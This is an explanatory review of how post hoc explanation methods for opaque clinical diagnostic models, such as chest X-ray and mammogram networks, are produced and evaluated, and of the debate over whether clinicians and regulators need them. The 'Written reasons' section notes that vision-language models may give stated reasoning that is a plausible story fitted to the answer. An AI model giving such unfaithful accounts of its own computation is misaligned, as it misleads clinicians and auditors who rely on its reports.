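# What counts as an adequate explanation when auditing opaque clinical AI models

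## What is being audited, and what do explanation methods produce?

A clinical diagnostic model is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a tissue slide or a list of laboratory values, and estimates whether the patient has a given disease. Most programs that read medical images are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of numerical settings, or weights, set by training on past cases. Such a network is called opaque because an engineer can print out every weight and still not know why it scored one patient as ill and another as healthy. In a transparent model, such as a points score for stroke risk, anyone can see how much each factor added to the total.

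Post hoc explanations are accounts of an opaque model's output, produced after the model has been trained. Auditors of medical AI use them heavily because the network itself is so hard to interpret. Depending on which of the many methods produced it, an explanation may be a coloured overlay, a list of numbers, an altered image or a paragraph of text, and how far anyone can rely on it depends first on what it contains.

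### A network that reads chest radiographs

AI products that read chest X-rays are a convenient case because they are already in use. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared one in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The product marks four categories of suspected abnormality, including nodules and air in the space around the lung. Hospitals in Europe run more than 2.8 million examinations a year through a product with the same underlying model.

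The parts are easier to see in a published research model. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) gathered 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital and trained networks to detect 14 observations on them. These include pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse, and the presence of support devices.

Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program to label the films, instead of having people re-read them all. The program went through the summary section of each radiologist's report and marked every observation as positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank. For example, "No pneumothorax" counts as negative and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. So the network learns to predict what a radiologist wrote, and that radiologist may have had the patient's notes as well as the film.

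The network has 121 layers. It receives a film at 320 × 320 pixels and returns 14 probabilities, one per observation. During training, software compares each probability *p* with the label *y* (1 for present, 0 for absent) and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is largest for a confident wrong answer. After three passes through the data, the weights stay fixed. The network then gives each new film a score for each observation, such as 0.72 for pneumothorax. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software flags the film to the radiologist.

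Suppose the software scores films from five patients. Three of the patients have a pneumothorax and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The other two do not, and score 0.4 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the software flags two of the three true cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises sensitivity to 100%, but the software also falsely flags the patient who scored 0.4. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, so it does not depend on the threshold. Here there are six such pairs, and the patient with the disease scores higher in five of them, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

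A model can achieve a good AUROC by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, so many of the films with a positive label also show a drain. A network can do well in testing by finding drains, but it will then miss the patient who has just arrived with a collapsed lung and no drain yet. A hospital's printed marker on the film can also be a shortcut if that hospital sends in more of the sick patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, lists the drain among the shortcuts that researchers have repeatedly found in chest models.

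Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The Stanford films date from 2002 to 2017. A hospital with newer X-ray machines, or with more patients too ill to stand for an X-ray, would give the network films unlike those it was trained on, and its scores could become less accurate even if nobody changed the software.

### Opacity, and what an audit is for

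*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) repeats Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from commercial or state secrecy, from the reader's lack of technical training, and from the model's complexity. Explanation methods address only the last of these. Even if a vendor published every weight of the chest network, specialists would still face 102,400 pixel values mixed through 121 layers, with no single weight that stands for "collapsed lung".

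An audit is a search for the ways a system goes wrong. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out five stages: defining the intended use and possible harms, mapping the parts of the system that could contribute to those harms, collecting the documents, testing, and reflecting on what to change. Both developers and hospital staff can carry out the audit, but hospital staff can alter only the conditions under which they use the model, while developers can alter the model itself.

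Liu and colleagues count an output as an algorithmic error if it is inaccurate, or if it is correct but the model reached it by a plainly flawed process, since the same process is likely to produce wrong answers later. By that definition, the chest network errs each time it flags a real pneumothorax because of the drain, even though a tally of right and wrong answers would count the output as correct. To catch the error, an auditor needs some evidence about how the model produced the score, which explanation methods are meant to provide.

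### Who asks for an explanation

The developer has to decide what to repair. If chest drains are raising the pneumothorax score, the remedy might be new labels or more films of untreated patients, so the developer wants to know about patterns across thousands of films. The developer can also cope with technical detail.

The regulator has to decide whether the product may be sold for a stated use. The regulators consulted in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) cared mainly about whether clinicians could work with the explanations safely, and showed little interest in how a model reached its decision on a particular case.

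A hospital decides whether to buy the product and, later, whether to keep using it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) applies the European Union's AI Act to a hospital and describes the management as the "deployer", with an interest in legal compliance and in whether clinicians will accept the system.

A clinician who sees a score of 0.72 for a patient has little time to decide whether to order another scan, put in a drain or set the flag aside. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* valued explanations of single cases, particularly when the explanation agreed with what they already knew. This preference is understandable, but such agreement is a weak reason to believe an explanation.

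Patients must decide whether to consent to the use of such a model and whether to contest decisions based on it. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 31 participants (73.8%) thought it important that a provider explain how an AI result led to a decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects the arguments over what consent strictly requires. Sceptics point out that patients have always consented to treatments on the basis of risks and benefits, without learning the mechanism. Their opponents answer that a doctor who can explain how a diagnosis came about treats the patient with more dignity and is more likely to persuade the patient to accept treatment. Radiologists disagree even about whether to tell patients that AI was used. Of the 18 in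 *From resistance to reliance* (2026), ten wanted patients informed and able to consent, while five saw no need to mention the AI as long as a radiologist reviewed the result.

These decisions need explanations of different scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the 0.72 for this patient, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all the inputs it might receive. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) linked this distinction to the difference between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to put it into service. Clinicians and patients mostly need local explanations, while regulators and hospitals mostly need global ones. Accurate local explanations do not necessarily combine into a global one, because a feature that hardly matters for one film may dominate the scores across the whole hospital.

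### Heatmaps and attributions

The overlay that radiologists see most often is a heatmap, and a common way to make one is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. An image network turns the film into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which has high values wherever some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last such stack. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's raw score for finding $c$, before its conversion to a probability. The method first calculates how much $y^c$ would change if each value in map $k$ rose slightly, and averages this over the $Z$ positions in the map:

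$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The average $\alpha^c_k$ is the importance of map $k$ for the finding. The method then adds up the maps with these weights and sets every negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Software stretches the result to the size of the film and colours it. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) made the heatmaps for *CheXNet*, an earlier chest network, with a forerunner of the method. That forerunner takes the weights from the network's final layer, so it works only for certain designs.

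The map is coarse because a 121-layer network of this design reduces a 320 × 320 film to a 10 × 10 grid by the last stack, so each cell covers a patch 32 pixels wide. The formula also sets negative totals to zero, which removes any region that lowered the score. The map shows where the score was raised but not what raised it. If the edge of a collapsed lung and a drain lie in the same patch, the same warm colour covers both.

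LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the network. The software divides the film into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs each copy through the network and records the score. Then it fits a surrogate model, a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches were visible. The fit minimises

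$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's score for an altered copy $z$, $g(z')$ is the surrogate's prediction from the list $z'$ of visible patches, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original film $x$. A cap on the number of patches with non-zero weights keeps the answer readable. Each remaining weight is an attribution, a number for that patch's share in the output.

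The user must choose the patches, the number of copies and the definition of resemblance, and the explanation can change with those choices. The method also cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of visible and hidden patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image. A model that relied on the overall exposure of a radiograph would raise the same difficulty.

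SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Start with the model's average score when none of the features are known, and reveal the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in expected score when it appears. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

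$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

For example, a film might show two features, a visible lung edge and a drain. Suppose the expected score is 0.10 with neither known, 0.40 with only the lung edge known, 0.50 with only the drain known, and 0.90 with both known. If the lung edge is considered first, it adds 0.30 and the drain adds 0.50. If the drain is considered first, each adds 0.40. Averaged over the two orders, the lung edge contributes 0.35 and the drain 0.45, which sum to the full rise of 0.80 from 0.10 to 0.90.

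Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this rule meets three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem does not define what it means for part of a film to be "unknown". Networks cannot take films with missing parts, so in practice the software fills the gap with values from other cases, often on the assumption that features vary independently. The resulting film may show a chest drain where no doctor would have put one. Exact calculation is also impractical for images, since even 50 patches have about a thousand trillion subsets, so software samples from them instead. An auditor can average the size of SHAP values over many patients to get a global ranking of features.

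### Altered images, concepts and prototypes

A counterfactual explanation shows how a film would have to change for the model to give a different result. An image generator typically searches for the smallest change to the original film that moves its score across the threshold. If the pneumothorax score drops from 0.72 to 0.30 when the generator erases the drain and leaves the lung alone, the radiologist learns how much the score depended on the drain, which a heatmap could not show. Durak and colleagues caution that such images are only as trustworthy as they are realistic. If the generator also smooths the lung edge when it removes the drain, the cause of the drop remains uncertain.

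Concept methods describe a model in terms that radiologists already use. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the auditor collects films that show a concept, such as a drain, and a control set of films that do not. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the values inside one of the network's layers. The direction that separates them, $v$, represents "drain" in that layer. For each film of a chosen class, the method then checks whether a small step along $v$ would raise the model's score for that class. The TCAV result is the fraction of films for which it would. A value of 0.9 for drains among films with a pneumothorax means that moving toward "drain" would raise the pneumothorax score in nine films out of ten. The result describes the class as a whole, and it depends on how well the auditor chose the example films. If all the drain films came from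 intensive care, the classifier could learn to recognize intensive care films as easily as drains.

Other designs build the explanation into the model. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes concept bottleneck models, which pass every prediction through a layer of named concepts that a user can inspect and edit. A prototype model learns typical image patches for each class and scores a new image by its similarity to them, so its explanation takes the form "this region resembles that stored example of a pneumothorax". Unlike a post hoc heatmap, this comparison is part of the model's calculation, but the network measures similarity using its own internal features, which may not be the ones a radiologist would use.

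### Written reasons

The newest form of explanation is prose. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can return a diagnosis along with sentences that justify it. Products are also moving toward text. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the US regulator had given its breakthrough designation to software that would draft preliminary radiograph reports covering more than 100 findings. A radiologist can check a drafted finding, such as "There is a right-sided pneumothorax", against the film. But a stated reason, such as "I concluded this from the visible lung edge", is a claim about the model's own computation, which the film cannot confirm. The model generates both sentences in the same way, word by word, and Durak and colleagues warn that the stated reasoning may be a plausible story made to fit the answer.

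## What must an explanation do to be adequate, and is one needed at all?

A heatmap or a written reason can look convincing and still misdescribe the model, so anyone who relies on one needs a standard for judging it. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for explanations in medical imaging, an order in which to test them and a card for reporting the results. The 2026 journal version carries a disclaimer that it represents the authors' views and not the agency's policy. The researchers wrote for the people who use a device, such as radiologists, rather than for its developers, and that choice affects the order of the tests.

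### Four criteria and a card

Consistency means that an explanation changes little when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as when a patient shifts slightly during the scan. Plausibility means that the explanation matches what a human expert would point to. A plausible heatmap for a pneumonia detector marks the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see pneumonia. Fidelity means that the explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not the model is right.

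The last criterion is usefulness. Lago and colleagues suggest having clinicians do the same task with and without the explanation, to see whether it makes them better or faster. They want the explanation to be relevant to the task as well as easy to understand, since a radiologist may understand a heatmap but gain nothing from it because it marks the wrong tissue.

The researchers prescribe testing explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and then usefulness, in that order. Evaluators can run the first three tests on stored images, but testing usefulness requires a study with medical professionals. Following this order should eliminate weak explanations before anyone pays for that study.

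The results go on a card that accompanies the device. One half describes the explanation method, its intended audience and task, its known failure cases and how the developer validated it. The other half reports the measurements. The researchers set no pass mark for any of the four criteria, so a device could have a complete card even if its explanation is poor. They leave it to others to define and justify thresholds for each application, and they expect consistency to matter most in some applications and fidelity in others.

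### The mammogram case study

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because software generated the images, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose without exposing anyone to radiation. They had trained a lesion detector on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, and it reached an AUROC of 1 on such images. For the case study, they used smaller lesions, 5 mm in radius, so that the detector would sometimes fail.

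The study compared two relatives of Grad-CAM, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps and colours the places where that pattern is strong, without using the network's score for a lesion. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network in turn and weights each part by its effect on that score.

To test consistency, the researchers lowered the dose and rotated the images, then compared the heatmaps before and after. One of their measures was intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels score 50/150, or about 0.33. The detector's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity of the heatmaps fluctuated notably. The researchers concluded that explanation methods can behave inconsistently under subtle changes.

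A heatmap that changes while the network's answer stays the same may still be faithful. The network can reach the same answer in a different way when the image is noisier, and a faithful heatmap should then change. One of the rotations was also 50 degrees, which is not subtle.

Ablation CAM did significantly better on plausibility because its hottest region lay closer to the true lesion. To test fidelity, the researchers scrambled some of the network's weights and, separately, blanked out the part of the image under each heatmap's hottest region and ran the image again. Both methods' heatmaps changed. Blanking out Ablation CAM's region also reduced the detector's accuracy, but blanking out Eigen CAM's did not, which suggests that the detector did not need the region Eigen CAM marked. The journal version of *Evaluating Explainability* cautions that accuracy can fall under such changes for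 several reasons, so a fall does not prove that the explanation identified the evidence the model used. No clinicians took part, so the case study has no result on usefulness.

### Why the order of testing matters

Ablation CAM scored highest on both plausibility and fidelity, so the order of the two tests did not affect the result. The order matters when the two criteria conflict, as in an example from Lago and colleagues. A classifier might separate sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the image background. A heatmap that marks the background would score low on plausibility when compared with outlines of the tumours, but high on fidelity, because it correctly shows what this flawed classifier uses. Lago and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess the two criteria independently, yet their own procedure tests fidelity only for explanations that have already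 passed for plausibility.

Suppose two methods explain this classifier with heatmaps, one marking the printed text in the corner of each image and the other marking the tumour. An evaluator who follows the prescribed order first compares both with the radiologists' outlines, then discards the corner heatmaps and keeps the tumour heatmaps. The tumour heatmaps then fail the fidelity test, because hiding the tumour doesn't change the classifier's score. The evaluator has no acceptable explanation left and may well blame the two methods, even though the fault is in the classifier.

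If the evaluator tests fidelity first, the tumour heatmaps fail and the corner heatmaps pass. Because the corner heatmaps passed, their zero overlap with the radiologists' outlines shows that the classifier uses the wrong part of the image. Low plausibility can come from a flawed explanation or a flawed model, and the evaluator needs the fidelity result to tell which.

Lago and colleagues put plausibility early because an explanation that fails it "may lack meaningful insight, regardless of its connection to the model's internal mechanisms". This is reasonable if the reader is a radiologist working through a list of patients, who can do little with a heatmap that highlights a corner of the image, but an auditor looking for shortcuts would value that highlight most.

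Saving money doesn't settle the order of the tests either. It is a good reason to test usefulness last, but on real mammograms fidelity is probably cheaper to test than plausibility, because a computer can hide regions and rerun the model overnight, whereas radiologists must be paid to outline the lesions. The synthetic mammograms didn't require that work because they came with the lesions already outlined.

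### Adequate for which decision?

The radiologist and the auditor disagree about the highlighted corner because they have different decisions to make. Other people who want explanations of the chest network also need them for different decisions. A developer can work with an ugly heatmap if it is faithful, but hospital managers cannot learn from any heatmap of a single film whether their own patients differ from the training cases in some way the network depends on.

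*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) holds that a model can be called explainable only to a particular audience and for a particular purpose. It treats explaining as communication that succeeds if the audience comes to understand something, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that a purpose requires. Someone who has memorized a textbook on computers but cannot work out why a machine has stopped does not understand computers well enough to repair one. A model is therefore explainable to the extent that an explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw the relevant inferences.

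Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. A military hospital in Beijing used it in its daily work. The model, which its developers called interpretable, is a weighted sum of nine inputs, some from brain scans and some from clinical records. It was 88% accurate on external validation data. It correctly predicted recovery for seven of eight patients who regained consciousness, although doctors had scored all eight below the threshold at which a family may legally withdraw life support.

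Nyrup and Robinson agree with the developers about neuroscientists, since a researcher can easily compare the weights with earlier findings about the brain. A physician deciding whether to adopt the model at a hospital with different patients is worse off, because some inputs measure activity in a brain network that also varies with depression, antidepressants, inflammation and childhood poverty. Nobody knows whether such differences would make the predictions less reliable.

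If the model predicts no recovery and a blood test suggests recovery, the clinician at the bedside needs to know whether the two reflect the same biological process, and cannot tell this from the nine weights. Although the model was transparent, people could fully explain it for only one of the three purposes. For the other two, they lacked knowledge about the brain that no description of the model could have supplied.

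Nyrup and Robinson accept that, in odd cases, this definition lets anything count as a good explanation. If the relatives of a coma patient believed in astrology, and the only aim were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, the position of the stars would be a good explanation. But they note that coherence is rarely the only aim, and that people in medical conversations usually want the truth as well. The aim of an audit is to find out how the model behaves, and a false account of the model cannot help with that. Their view therefore gives an auditor a reason to relax the demand for plausibility, but not the demand for fidelity.

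*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the theory, treats explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. It still counts faithfulness as part of an explanation's quality, but adds how well the explanation fits people's goals, tools and circumstances. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* describes similar advice to radiologists in a 2026 perspective in the American Journal of Roentgenology, which calls for technical robustness, adaptation to the user and a match between the explanation and the clinical task.

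### The case for validation without explanation

Some critics think that clinicians and regulators can do without explanations if the model has performed well in testing. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection against bias when clinicians make decisions about individual patients. They regard rigorous validation as a more direct route to those goals, both internal (on held-back cases from the same source as the training data) and external (on cases from elsewhere). They also caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

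Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, go further and argue that explanations can do harm. A post hoc explanation gives a rationale that need not be the actual reason for the output. The user comes away with what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Their main target is the surrogate model. It can never match the opaque model perfectly, they point out, because then there would be no difference between the two. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses much the same point to argue for replacing opaque models outright.)

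They list several drawbacks. Users may fit a simple rationale into a story they already believe and become overconfident. After an error, an investigator may have to piece together partial rationales from several opaque components, which could hide the source of the mistake. And if regulators allowed only models that developers could explain well, they might exclude the most accurate ones, particularly for images.

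An explanation can be incomplete and still true, so the point about imperfect matching proves less than it seems to. If cleanly erasing the drain from a film lowers the pneumothorax score, the radiologist has learned a fact about the network itself, even though almost all the rest of its computation remains unknown. Babic and colleagues recommend something close to this, letting users request the model's output for variations of the input. Their strong objection to explanations that describe a stand-in for the model applies much less to experiments on the model.

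Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. But confident explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. A heatmap that agrees with current medical opinion deserves some of the same suspicion, because that opinion may be wrong.

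Babic and colleagues compare medical AI with an approved drug. Many physicians know little about a drug's trials but reasonably trust the drug because a regulator and other experts have examined it. When Babic and colleagues wrote, however, most AI devices had reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without any clinical trial, so they had not received the scrutiny that makes trust in a drug reasonable. Babic and colleagues therefore call for more trials, at least for riskier devices.

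Babic and colleagues also allow exceptions. They accept post hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test. And if a model's predictions determine which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they want a transparent model from the start, even a less accurate one, because fairness requires rules that people can inspect in advance.

### What validation can miss

A validation study measures performance on the cases in its sample. A test set might contain 1,000 cases of pneumothorax, 900 of them in patients who already have a chest drain. A network that finds 98% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without would find 922 cases (882 + 40), an overall sensitivity of 92%. A second hospital that treats its patients the same way would get a similar figure, so external validation would appear to confirm the result. Yet the network would miss 60 of the 100 untreated patients,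 who need the alert most.

Something similar happened with a real network that detects hip fractures on emergency department X-rays, which Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) studied in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. Its developers had trained it on films from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The network outperformed five radiologists on 200 films with a fracture and 200 without, and it also did very well on films from Stanford. But when the researchers audited it for unexpected behaviour, they found troubling errors on patients with atypical anatomy, serious enough to hinder safe use, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*.

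This audit is a good argument against trusting a high AUROC from two hospitals, but a weaker one for explanations. Oakden-Rayner had co-written the case for validation a year earlier, and the two positions are compatible. Liu and colleagues, who include Oakden-Rayner and Ghassemi, recommend that auditors search the errors for patterns, compare error rates between subgroups and deliberately try to make the model fail. Auditors can do all of this using only the model's inputs and outputs.

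An explanation can help a tester decide what to test. There are too many possible subgroups to check them all, and a tester with no reason to suspect drains may never separate the films by drain. A faithful explanation showing that the score depended on drains would lead the tester to split the films and find the 98% and the 40%. Those two figures, rather than the explanation, would be the evidence against the network.

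The two sides hold similar views on using explanations for auditing. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk that Ghassemi gave in 2020, reports both the concern that explanations lead doctors to trust AI too much and the advice to use them for auditing and monitoring. The two sides still disagree about whether clinicians should see explanations at the bedside and whether regulators should require them.

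In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They want thorough validation by default and would decide for each application whether it needs an explanation. Software that speeds up image reconstruction might not need one, while a tool that predicts complications might, so that clinicians can judge the reasons behind the predicted risk. They also point out that clinical trials often use unrepresentative patients and go out of date, and that an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial.

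Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs too. They note that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. One could add that a network's accuracy, unlike a pill's contents, can vary between hospitals, depending on the scanner and on how early doctors put in drains.

They concede, however, that explanations are harder to judge for images. A clinician knows what glucose is, so if an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out a patient's glucose level, the clinician can consider whether that reason makes sense. But if a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognized a kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

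*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post hoc explanations are valuable at the bedside even though they only approximate the model's reasoning. It notes that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. An approximate explanation can still give a doctor functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the input changed. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the opaque model alone.

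Functional understanding is a sensible goal, but it still requires a faithful explanation. A doctor who believes that the pneumothorax score depends on the lung edge will expect the network to catch an untreated patient. If the score depends on the chest drain instead, the doctor will be wrong about the patient it matters most to catch. As Hatherley and colleagues say, the explanation need not reproduce the network's internal steps, but it must be right about what would change the score.

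Some researchers still doubt that explanations are helpful or always necessary. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review of AI in oncology, argues that many explanation methods risk adding to the uncertainty instead of removing it. Blackman (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

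That distinction seems right for the chest network. A radiologist who reads every film may still notice a collapsed lung that the network missed because there was no drain. But if the software clears films as normal without a human reader, somebody has to discover its dependence on drains before it is used.

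## How are heatmaps tested against experts and against the model?

Researchers measure a heatmap's plausibility by comparing it with experts' outlines, and its fidelity by changing the network or the image. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) looked at 102 studies that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. More than half neither computed a score for the explanations nor asked physicians to judge them, and only 5% did both.

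### Scoring a heatmap against an outline

A heatmap has a value at every pixel, so to compare it with an outline, an evaluator first picks a cut-off and keeps the pixels above it. Intersection over union then measures the overlap. Suppose a radiologist outlines a pneumothorax of 2,000 pixels, and the kept part of the heatmap has 6,000 pixels, 1,600 of them inside the outline. Together the two regions cover 6,400 pixels, so the score is 1,600/6,400, or 0.25. The heatmap covers 80% of the pneumothorax but scores low because 4,400 of its 6,000 pixels lie outside the outline.

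The pointing game is a less strict test. The evaluator counts a hit if the hottest pixel in a heatmap lies inside the outline, and the score is the share of images with a hit. This suits a radiologist who wants to know where to look and will find the borders unaided, but a large target is easy to hit by chance. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a measure called lift, the share of the map's heat inside the outline divided by the share of the image the outline covers. A map with the same heat everywhere has a lift of 1.

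Their results on 859 brain MRI slices with tumours show how much these scores depend on the size of the target. The last layer of their network divides each slice into an 8 × 8 grid. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of that grid, and Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of cases. For meningiomas, which are about three times as large, the figure was 46.9%. The network was excellent at recognizing pituitary tumours, and a map with cells bigger than the tumour cannot reliably point into it, so the misses are poor evidence that the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

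### How well do heatmaps find disease?

An early benchmark on the Stanford chest films compared seven heatmap methods across ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings so that the comparison would account for disagreement between experts about borders. Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average it scored 24% below the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29% below them in the pointing game. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, and its overlap score for lung lesions was 76% below the radiologists'. It beat their overlap score on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

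The oddest result was for support devices, a category that includes chest drains. The network detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the hottest point of the heatmap lay on a device in only about 36% of films. Either the network recognized the devices from something else in the film or the heatmap failed to mark the region the network used, and the benchmark could not show which.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) added a stricter comparison for heatmaps in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged the outlines from their training and validation films into a single mask and used it as the "heatmap" for every patient. The mask shows only where the disease tends to be, and contains no information about the individual patient or the network.

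Researchers scored a fixed mask and eight heatmap methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of outlined pixels that the map marks. The curve plots both as the cut-off for marking a pixel changes, and a perfect map would score 1. On films with a pneumothorax, the fixed mask scored 0.142. Only one method, XRAI, was significantly better, at 0.224, and four were significantly worse. On films with pneumonia, the mask scored 0.465, higher than every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519.

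Arun and colleagues recommend using networks trained specifically to locate the disease when the aim is to locate an abnormality. The ones they trained did better than any heatmap, at 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia. This is good advice, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because a second network that finds the pneumothorax doesn't show how the first one arrived at its score.

Scans with many slices are even harder for heatmaps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional three-dimensional network without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist rated 37 as marking a slice that contained the lesion and none as pointing to the lesion's core. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), an external validation study,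 provides more recent evidence on chest films.

### Why a heatmap on the lesion proves little

Good localisation on these benchmarks is not enough to show that a heatmap is faithful to the network. Arun's fixed mask would rank respectably on them, although it explains nothing. A heatmap can land on the disease because of where the disease usually is, or because the method picks out prominent structures in any image. Even when the heatmap reflects the evidence the network used, that evidence may be a chest drain that happens to lie over the pneumothorax.

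A heatmap can also be accurate without matching the expert's outline if the network relies on something outside the lesion, as the classifier that used the image background did. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognizes a car partly from the road beneath it. The brain MRI results may include a medical example. Gliomas occupy nearly as many grid cells as meningiomas, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside only 9.4% of the gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognize a glioma partly from the swelling around it and the way it displaces nearby tissue, both of which lie outside the tumour's outline. They didn't test this, but if they are right, some of the heatmaps that missed the tumour accurately showed what the network used.

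Jin and colleagues argue that human judgement cannot measure fidelity, because no human knows in advance what the network uses. They had six neurosurgeons rate heatmaps for a network that grades brain tumours from four types of MRI image. One surgeon reported spending 90% of the reading time on the contrast-enhanced type, and marked down a heatmap that located the tumour well on a different type. This is a reasonable judgement of plausibility, but the network may have graded the tumour from the images that the surgeon skims.

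### Small changes to the image

The mammogram case study tested only whether heatmaps stayed the same under changes that should not matter. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, also tested whether heatmaps changed when the model's prediction did. Their measure, the prediction-saliency correlation, is high when heatmaps and predictions change together.

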